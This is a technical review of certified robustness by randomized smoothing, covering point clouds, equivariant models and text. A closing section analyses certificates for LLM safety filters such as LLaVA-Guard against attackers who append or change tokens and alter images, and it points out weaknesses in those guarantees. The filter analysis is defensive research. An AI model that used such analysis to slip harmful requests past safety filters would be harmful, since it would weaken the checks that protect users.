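A single point in the plane shows how large the difference can be. Put the point almost at the origin, with σ = 0.5 and pA = 0.8. A rotation-invariant classifier can use only the noisy point's distance from the origin, and the worst one gives label A to everything inside a circle of radius q. The noise lands inside this circle with probability

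1 − exp( −q²/(2σ²) ) = 0.8,

which gives q = 0.90. If the attacker now moves the point outwards, half of its noisy copies still fall inside the circle at a distance of 0.73. The flat boundary allows only 0.42. Schuchardt and Günnemann found the same 0.73 for whole clouds under an attacker who enlarges them, when the cloud's norm (the length of its table of coordinates) was 0.01.

If the point starts far from the origin, the circle is much larger and almost straight near the point. The worst invariant classifier then looks like the worst ordinary classifier, and the advantage of using invariance vanishes. The tight certificate can therefore help against arbitrary movements only when the cloud's norm is not much larger than σ.

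For general clouds, the worst rotation-invariant classifier uses the average

β_X(Z) = average over all rotations R of exp( ⟨RZ, X⟩/σ² ),

where ⟨RZ, X⟩ multiplies matching coordinates and adds up the products. This average is large when the noisy cloud Z resembles X at some angle. The classifier gives label A when β_X′(Z)/β_X(Z) is below a threshold. In the plane, the ratio depends on only four normally distributed numbers, however many points the cloud has, so a computer can simulate it without running the network. One such certificate took 0.05 seconds. In three dimensions, the average over rotations requires numerical integration, and a certificate took 6.3 seconds.

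### What the experiments found

Schuchardt and Günnemann tested both certificates on two datasets. ModelNet40 contains 12,311 computer-aided designs of objects in 40 categories, and they turned each design into 1,024 points in space. They also turned the MNIST digits into flat clouds of 1,024 points and merged 6 and 9 into one class, since a rotation-invariant classifier cannot separate them. The base classifiers were PointNet and DGCNN, a network that also uses each point's nearest neighbours. They made both invariant by centring the clouds and averaging over poses. A third classifier combined the poses with a learned weighting. All certificates used 10,000 copies per bound and an error rate of 0.001.

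The smoothed networks kept an accuracy of at least 50% only for σ up to about 0.25. The point clouds had an average norm of 10.67 for the digits and 19.17 for ModelNet40, which is more than 40 times σ. Under the single-point argument, the tight certificate should have almost no advantage here, and it had almost none in the experiments.

In one test, they added a random perturbation of length 0.1 to each cloud and then rotated it by up to 10 degrees, with σ = 0.1. The ordinary certificate succeeded for almost no clouds at 2 degrees. No network could have done much better, because a 2-degree rotation moves a digit of average norm by 0.37, and the largest distance that can be certified from 10,000 copies is 0.32. The orbit-based and tight certificates gave almost the same results at every angle, as expected when alignment undoes the rotation. The tight certificate was never the only one to succeed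 on a sample.

The other test enlarged the digits, which involves no rotation. The two certificates again gave similar results, but adding translation invariance helped. With σ = 0.2, certificates using only rotation invariance extended to a perturbation length of about 0.62, close to the sampling limit of 0.64. With both invariances, some reached 0.8. Enlarging a digit about the origin also shifts it if its centre lies elsewhere, and centring discards this shift. To raise the limit from 0.64 to 0.8, the shift must account for at least 36% of the squared movement, so some digits were probably well off centre.

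The orbit-based certificate therefore seems the better choice in practice. It is easier to compute and also covers reflection and reordering, for which Schuchardt and Günnemann did not derive tight certificates. The tight version has its largest advantage when the noise is much larger than the object, but their networks stopped working at much lower noise levels.

### Which noise keeps the invariance

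The orbit argument needs the smoothed classifier to be invariant, and an invariant base classifier does not guarantee this. Let the base classifier f ignore rotation, and let E be the noise. A random copy of the rotated cloud RX is

RX + E = R( X + R⁻¹E ).

Since f is invariant to the outer rotation, the vote at RX under the noise E equals the vote at X under the noise R⁻¹E. If R⁻¹E has the same distribution as E, then the votes at RX and X under E are equal for every such f. Independent Gaussian noise of equal width in every coordinate has this property for all rotations and reflections, because its density depends only on the length of E.

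The same argument covers reordering if the noise on each point is independent and follows the same distribution. For translation, any additive noise that doesn't depend on the input works, because the noisy copies of a shifted cloud are shifted noisy copies of the original.

Uniform noise on a cube around each point fails for most rotations, because a cube turned by 45 degrees no longer covers the same region. Uniform noise on a ball would work, but its certificate would need a different radius formula. Some models are invariant only to rotations around the vertical axis, which would suit street scans, where up and down matter. For these models, Gaussian noise can have one standard deviation vertically and another horizontally.

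Scaling breaks the pattern. If the attacker multiplies the cloud by a factor s, a random copy is

sX + E = s( X + E/s ).

A scale-invariant base classifier gives the same output with or without the outer factor s, so the vote at sX equals the vote at X under noise of width σ/s. Shrinking the cloud to half its size has the same effect on the vote as doubling the noise.

This can change the smoothed label. Consider a base classifier that returns A when a single point's direction from the origin is within 20 degrees of the positive horizontal axis, and B otherwise. Scaling the point doesn't change the output, because only direction matters. For a point on the axis at distance 1 and noise with σ = 0.2, A gets 91% of the vote. At distance 1/4, the same noise spreads the noisy copies over a much wider range of angles, and A gets only about a third of the vote. The smoothed classifier therefore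 returns A for the first point and B for the second, although the base classifier returns A for both.

To keep the invariance, the noise has to grow with the cloud. Let S(X) be a measure of size that doubles when the cloud doubles, such as the root-mean-square distance of its points from their centre, and add noise of width σ · S(X). A scale-invariant base classifier gives such a copy the same label as

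X/S(X) + ordinary noise of width σ.

We can therefore apply the ordinary certificate to rescaled clouds. It covers every attacked cloud X′ for which

‖ X′/S(X′) − X/S(X) ‖ < σ · Φ⁻¹(pA).

The choice of size measure affects how much an attacker can change a rescaled cloud. Schuchardt and Günnemann prepared their clouds by fitting each into a sphere of radius 1, so the farthest point sets the size. If a system rescaled every received cloud this way, an attacker who moved the farthest point out by 0.1 would shrink all the others by 9%. For a ModelNet40 cloud of average norm, this moves the rescaled cloud by about 1.7, well outside any radius in these experiments. If the system instead measured size by the root-mean-square distance, moving that point would change the size by only 0.03%, and the whole cloud would shift by about 0.005 in addition to the movement of the point itself.

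The table collects the results for noise on the coordinates of a point cloud. All four kinds keep invariance to translation and reordering.

| Noise | Rotation | Scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, equal width in all directions | kept | lost |
| Uniform or Laplace, separate for each coordinate | quarter turns only | lost |
| Gaussian, different width vertically | around the vertical axis | lost |
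| Gaussian, width proportional to root-mean-square size | kept | kept |

### Tasks whose answers should move with the input

Invariance suits classification, because a rotated chair is still a chair. Other tasks need an output that changes with the input. If a model predicts the force on each atom of a molecule, its predictions should rotate with the molecule. A model with this property is equivariant, meaning f(t·x) = t·f(x) for every transformation t in the group.

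An unchanged answer would be wrong for such a task, so the usual definition of robustness does not fit. Schuchardt and colleagues replace it by undoing the transformation before they compare the answers. A prediction is robust, in their definition, if

distance( f(x), t⁻¹·f(t·x′) ) ≤ δ

for every transformation t and every x′ within a distance ε of x. The tolerance ε limits small errors in the input, and δ limits the change they may cause in the output.

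For an equivariant model, f(t·x′) equals t·f(x′), so t⁻¹ cancels t and the expression becomes the distance between f(x) and f(x′). Ordinary robustness therefore implies the stronger property. 3DVerifier, a tool that checks PointNet without random sampling, proves robustness to perturbations of length 0.959 on average. Since PointNet ignores the order of points, the same figure holds when distance is measured after matching the points as closely as possible. Gaussian smoothing reached at most 0.8 in the tests by Schuchardt and colleagues, but it also works on DGCNN, which 3DVerifier cannot handle.

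For smoothing, equivariance has to survive every step. The noise must move with the input, as in the previous section, and so must the rule that combines many outputs into one. The choice of rule depends on the output:

- **Labels for each point**, such as "wing" or "engine": a separate majority vote per point works, because reordering the points reorders the votes.
- **Bounded numbers:** an average keeps rotations, but its certificate requires known limits on the outputs.
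- **Unbounded numbers without a direction:** a median needs no limits. Taken coordinate by coordinate, however, it does not generally turn with the outputs.
- **Forces and other vectors:** center smoothing returns the centre of the smallest ball that holds at least half of the outputs. When the outputs turn, the ball turns with them.

Schuchardt and colleagues used center smoothing on MD17, which contains simulated configurations of eight molecules. The base model, DimeNet++, predicted forces with average errors between 0.19 and 0.74 kcal/mol/Å. With noise of 1 femtometre and perturbations of up to 2 femtometres, the certified change in the forces was on average 2 to 13 times smaller than these errors.

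These perturbations are tiny compared with a typical bond between two carbon atoms, which is about 150,000 femtometres long. Schuchardt and colleagues are concerned with measurement errors and errors from earlier simulation steps, not attackers. Wider noise certifies larger perturbations, but the certified change in the forces grows roughly in proportion. By this scaling, noise of 100 femtometres would give a certified change of about 8 to 50 times the model's average error, which is too large to be useful for most purposes.

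SphereNet had lower errors than SchNet, an older model, but weaker certified stability. Its certified changes ranged from 0.35 to 1.61 kcal/mol/Å, compared with 0.04 to 0.12 for SchNet. Its results also varied much more between training runs.

In the ModelNet40 classification tests, the noise level mattered more than the network. When σ rose from 0.05 to 0.25, accuracy on unaltered clouds fell from 88% to 75.5% for smoothed PointNet and from 90.4% to 79.9% for smoothed DGCNN. The largest certified distance grew in proportion to σ, as the Gaussian formula implies.

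The framework also applies to graphs, such as networks of scientific papers linked by citations. The natural distance between two graphs is the smallest number of links one must add or remove to make them match, over all relabellings of their items. This distance is prohibitively hard to compute for large graphs, but a certificate for an equivariant model still holds for it, because proving the certificate doesn't require finding the best relabelling.

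For Cora-ML, a collection of 2,708 linked papers, Schuchardt and colleagues used noise that removes each link with probability 0.8 and adds each missing one with probability 0.001. Only 0.14% of the possible links exist, so even the small addition probability gives a random copy more than three false links for every true one that survives. The certificates allowed far more removals than additions, and counting each addition more heavily against the attacker's budget increased certified accuracy substantially.

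All these guarantees assume that the task has the symmetry and that the model has it exactly. Schuchardt and colleagues note that image interpolation can make a model's symmetry inexact, and they list certificates for "almost equivariant" models as an open problem.

### Later work

*Certified L2-Norm Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Recognition in the Frequency Domain* (2025) presents FreqCert, which certifies point clouds without Gaussian noise. It divides each cloud into 32 smaller clouds of 128 points, guided by the frequencies in the cloud's shape. On ModelNet40, FreqCert was more robust than Gaussian smoothing at every perturbation size tested. The comparison used σ = 0.5 for the Gaussian noise, twice the largest value that Schuchardt and colleagues tried on this dataset. Their accuracy was already falling at σ = 0.25, so Gaussian smoothing with a smaller σ might have compared better with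 FreqCert on small perturbations.

The orbit argument could also extend such a method, because it applies to any certified region, however it was obtained. This would require the final classifier to be invariant, including the step that divides the cloud.

*AdaptDel* (2025) cites the equivariant framework in its work on sequences, where a natural distance counts insertions, deletions and substitutions. It smooths by deleting random parts of a sequence at an adaptable rate. Deletion changes the length of the input, so the Gaussian ball has no direct counterpart in this setting.

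## Text: reordering and replacing words

The order of the words in a sentence usually carries information, unlike the order of the points in a point cloud. Certificates for word order are unusually simple because a text can be rearranged in only finitely many ways. Word replacements are harder to certify because a single new word can reverse the meaning.

### Reordering: all or nothing

Take a twelve-word review: "Critics hated this film, but I personally loved almost every single minute." Its words have 12!, or 479,001,600, possible orders. The rearrangements, called permutations, form a group. Suppose smoothing shuffles the words only within blocks of four:

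critics hated this film | but I personally loved | almost every single minute

Each block has 24 orders, so there are 24³ = 13,824 such shuffles. They form a subgroup H of the group of all permutations, because combining or undoing them never moves a word out of its block. Let U be a shuffle drawn uniformly from H, and let a be the attacker's permutation. Then U·a is the total permutation in a random copy of the attacked sentence.

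If a belongs to H, then U·a is also uniform on H, so a majority of any size is enough to certify the reordering, as with uniform noise on a whole group.

If a lies outside H, then U·a always does too, since undoing U would otherwise put a back in H. The original and the attacked sentence then have no random copy in common. A base classifier could label every copy of the first A and every copy of the second B, so even pA = 1 guarantees nothing. The total variation distance is therefore 0 for reorderings inside H and 1 for all others. (If a text repeats a word, some permutations outside H produce the same text as one inside it, and these are safe as well.)

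The certificate does not depend on how far the words move. It covers reversing the words within each of the three blocks, which moves them by 24 positions in total, but no black-box certificate can cover swapping the neighbours "film" and "but", which moves them by two. If a classifier returns A exactly when the first four words are "critics", "hated", "this" and "film", in any order, that swap would change a unanimous vote for A to no votes for A. The certificate covers one in 34,650 of the possible orders.

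Shuffling all twelve words makes H the whole group, so any majority certifies the label for every order. One of those orders is "Critics loved this film, but I personally hated almost every single minute." Both reviews have the same random copies, so the smoothed classifier must give them the same label, although the first reviewer liked the film and the second did not. A classifier smoothed with block shuffling can still give them different labels, because "hated" stays in the first block of one review and in the second block of the other.

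A classifier that sorts the words alphabetically before processing them provides the same guarantee with only one run, because it is invariant to every reordering. Sorting within blocks does the same for block shuffles.

### Checking Text-CRS

*Text-CRS* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2023) gave the first certificates for reordering words, and it also covers synonym replacement, insertion and deletion. For synonym replacement, smoothing randomly replaces words with synonyms, with the closest ones most likely. For insertion, it shuffles the whole text and adds Gaussian noise to the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the words. For deletion, it shuffles the text and deletes each word with a fixed probability.

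For reordering alone, smoothing divides the positions at random into groups of equal size and shuffles within each group. The size of an attack is the sum of the distances that all the words move. The certificate covers attacks up to

λ · (pA − pB),

where λ is half the group size in the experiments. (The description of the method also uses λ for the whole group size.)

Compared with the subgroup result, this formula certifies too little in some cases and too much in others. When smoothing shuffles all twelve words, the formula covers a total movement of at most 6, but the true certificate also covers reversing the sentence, which is a total movement of 72. With smaller groups, the formula covers too much. In a text of 200 positions with groups of 50, it certifies a swap of two neighbouring words once pA reaches 0.54, but if the groups are fixed and the two words are in different groups,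 no value of pA is high enough to certify that swap.

The paper does not say whether each random copy gets new groups. New groups would help, but the formula would still not hold. Even then, at least 38% of the copies would be in orders that the swapped text can never produce, so certifying the swap would require a pA of at least 0.88.

The error seems to come from treating a shuffle as independent uniform noise added to each word's position. In *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers*, Lee, Yuan and colleagues (2019) proved a radius of the same form, λ · (2pA − 1), for noise of this kind. In a shuffle, however, two words never land on the same position, and no word leaves its group. The proof for inserted words in *Text-CRS* does use the correct argument, that a complete shuffle has the same distribution whatever order the text starts in.

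The correct argument also strengthens the certificate for insertions. In a text of 200 positions, inserting a word at the front counts as a total movement of 398, above the formula's maximum of 100. This limit on movement is unnecessary because the smoothing shuffles the whole text, so only the condition on the embeddings remains.

Zhang and colleagues tested an older recurrent network (LSTM) and the language model BERT on news articles, Amazon product reviews and IMDB film reviews. The table compares the ordinary networks with versions smoothed by complete shuffling.

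| Data and network | Ordinary accuracy | Reordering attacks that failed on the ordinary network | Certified accuracy, complete shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|
| News, LSTM | 91.8% | 76.4% | 92.4% |
| News, BERT | 93.7% | 49.4% | 94.4% |
| Amazon, LSTM | 89.8% | 54.2% | 88.4% |
| Amazon, BERT | 94.4% | 5.3% | 93.8% |
| IMDB, LSTM | 86.2% | 40.2% | 83.4% |
| IMDB, BERT | 91.5% | 7.5% | 91.8% |

The subgroup result implies that the figures in the last column hold for every possible order of the words, which is more than the paper claims. The published curves drop to zero at some radius, but for complete shuffling they should be flat. The certified figures come from 500 texts per dataset and have a standard error of at least one percentage point, so smoothing probably did not improve accuracy even where the last column is higher than the first.

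On the full test sets, training with complete shuffling lowered accuracy by at most 1.5 points. The paper's explanation is that BERT represents each word as a weighted sum of all the words, which reduces the effect of their order. But reordering fooled the ordinary BERT in about 95% of the attempts on Amazon reviews, so the network's design can't be the whole reason. The topic of an article and the tone of a review probably depend mostly on which words occur, and training on shuffled text probably teaches the network to rely on them. Accuracy would fall far more on a task that depends on word order, such as working out who sued whom.

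### Replacing one word

Now suppose smoothing keeps each word with probability κ and otherwise replaces it with a different word, chosen uniformly from a vocabulary of V words. Each replacement has probability β = (1 − κ)/(V − 1). Lee and colleagues give an exact method for certifying robustness under this noise, and we can do the calculation by hand for one changed word.

Suppose the attacker changes "loved" to "hated". Only that position in the copies matters.

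| Word in the random copy | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
| loved | κ | β |
| any third word | 1 − κ − β | 1 − κ − β |
| hated | β | κ |

If κ is larger than β, the worst base classifier gives label A first to the copies with "loved", which become rare after the attack, and then to copies with a third word. Label A loses κ − β of the vote, so for κ up to one half the prediction is safe when

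pA > 1/2 + κ − β.

For larger κ, these two kinds of copy are no longer enough to decide the majority, and the same calculation gives a threshold of 1 − β/(2κ). With a vocabulary of 30,000 words and κ = 0.5, the threshold is 0.99998, but even 100,000 unanimous copies only establish that pA is at least 0.99993. In practice, a majority vote can't certify a single changed word unless the noise replaces more than half of the text.

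### A constant guarantee erases the text

For several changed words, it helps to describe the same noise differently. With probability s = κ − β it leaves a word alone, and otherwise it draws a word from the whole vocabulary, which may happen to be the original. If it redraws all d changed positions, the copy no longer depends on what the attacker did. This happens with probability (1 − s)^d, so a sufficient condition for certifying any d changes is

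pA > 1.5 − (1 − s)^d.

The table applies this to the twelve-word review, again with a 30,000-word vocabulary. Where the condition would require a pA above 1, the exact threshold is just below 1.

| s | Average number of words left alone | pA for 1 change | pA for 3 changes | pA for all 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 3.0 | 0.75 | over 0.999 | over 0.999 |
| 0.10 | 1.2 | 0.60 | 0.77 | over 0.999 |
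| 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.96 |
| 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.61 |

Certifying all twelve changes with a realistic vote requires noise that redraws every word in more than half of the copies. At s = 0, any majority certifies every change, but each copy is twelve random words, so the smoothed classifier gives the same label to all twelve-word texts. The noise at s = 0 is again uniform on a group. If we number the vocabulary and let the numbers wrap around, replacing words means shifting their numbers, and the orbit of a text contains every text of the same length.

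Zeng, Zheng and colleagues, in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, hide words behind a blank symbol instead of replacing them. Masking has the same limit, because a copy is unaffected by the attack only if the blanks hide every changed word. The condition above therefore applies with s equal to the probability of keeping a word, and it is exact for masking.

Restricting the replacements to similar words preserves more of the meaning. *SAFER* (2020) draws each replacement uniformly from a set of words chosen for the original word, and *CluCERT* (2025) masks some words and fills the gaps with similar ones. If the vocabulary splits into separate synonym sets, uniform replacement within them gives the subgroup result again, with full protection against swaps within a set and none against swaps between sets. When the sets overlap, the protection is partial.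 If two words have sets of 100 with 80 words in common, the total variation distance between their replacement distributions is 0.2, and certifying a swap of one for the other requires a vote share above 0.7.

### Text and images in one certificate

Some of this work aims to protect safety filters, which decide whether a request to an AI system is harmful. In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) certified a filter based on GPT-4o against an average of 2.02 changed tokens (words or word pieces). They also certified a filter based on Llama-3-8B against an average of 6.41 added tokens, for attackers who could only add text at the end.

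Many filters also have to judge images. A harmless picture and a harmless caption can together make an insulting meme, so protecting each separately is not enough. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, May 2026) therefore combines random word replacement with Gaussian pixel noise.

The two kinds of noise are independent, so their likelihood ratios multiply and the logarithms add. Let γ₁ be the ratio of new to old probability for a noisy text, r the length of the attacker's change to the image, and u the distance that the pixel noise moves the image in that direction. The logarithm of the joint ratio is

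log γ₁ + (r·u − r²/2)/σ².

The worst base classifier gives label A to the text-image pairs with the lowest values of this number. For each noisy text, the boundary among the noisy images is flat, and its position depends on γ₁. To compute the certificate, a program finds the cut-off below which the pairs have total probability pA, then computes the probability of those same pairs after the attack. It repeats this for the worst allowed change to the text.

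A small case shows why we can't simply combine two separate certificates. Let the text noise mask each word with probability 0.9, let pA be 0.9, and let the attacker change one word. The text certificate alone requires a pA of 0.6, and the image certificate alone covers changes up to 1.28σ. If the attacker does both, the worst classifier first labels A the 10% of copies that show the changed word, and all of those votes vanish. That leaves 0.8 of the vote among copies with total probability 0.9, and 0.5 of it must survive. The joint radius is

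σ · ( Φ⁻¹(0.8/0.9) − Φ⁻¹(0.5/0.9) ) = 1.08σ.

Delattre and colleagues ran their main test on LLaVA-Guard, a filter that reads text and images together, using 400 memes that it classified as unsafe only when text and image were combined. The averages below come from 100 of these memes for which at least one method gave a useful certificate, so they overstate the protection for the full set. The joint image radius allows for one added token.

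| Smoothing | Image radius | Tokens added at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Image only | 3.99 | 0 |
| Text only | 0 | 3.26 |
| Both | 3.76 | 3.07 |

When the attacker could change tokens anywhere in the text, the joint method certified 0.33 tokens on average, compared with 1.02 for text smoothing alone. On a broader benchmark of 1,680 samples, only 7.5% were unsafe only when text and image were combined. For those samples, the certificates averaged 3.62 added tokens and an image radius of 3.37.

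The smoothed filter calls an input unsafe when more than 0.0046% of the copies are unsafe, or about one in 21,700, so these certificates don't guarantee that a majority are. A system that rejects an input at the first unsafe copy would catch an input at this threshold with 99% probability if it drew 100,000 copies, but with only 37% probability if it drew 10,000, the number used in the tests. Such a low threshold could cause many false alarms, but the paper's accuracy figures don't measure them. The figures start at 100% without noise, which suggests that the test set contained only inputs the ordinary filter already flagged.

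Without image noise, applying smoothing to the whole text reduced the filter's accuracy to 76% when a tenth of the tokens were replaced, 32% when a quarter were, and 4% when half were. A majority certificate for one changed token requires replacing at least half of the tokens. When smoothing was restricted to the added tokens, accuracy stayed at 95% with a quarter of them replaced and 89% with half replaced.

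The next table shows how the noise on the added tokens affected the joint certificates.

| Probability of replacing a token | Examples certified | Mean number of added tokens covered | Mean image radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 82% | 2.29 | 4.99 |
| 0.25 | 71% | 3.07 | 3.21 |
| 0.5 | 59% | 4.00 | 3.24 |
| 1.0 | 41% | 8.00 | 4.57 |

The unrounded percentages are all multiples of 1/17, so the sample may have been as small as 17 examples. The last row is informative even if the sample was that small, because at that setting smoothing replaces every added token with a random one, which erases whatever the attacker wrote. The certificate should then be constant, and its mean of 8.00 matches the largest number of tokens the paper considers.

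This kind of noise seems to require knowing where the user's text ends and the attacker's begins. Given that boundary, a filter could delete the added tokens and certify the text part without any random copies.
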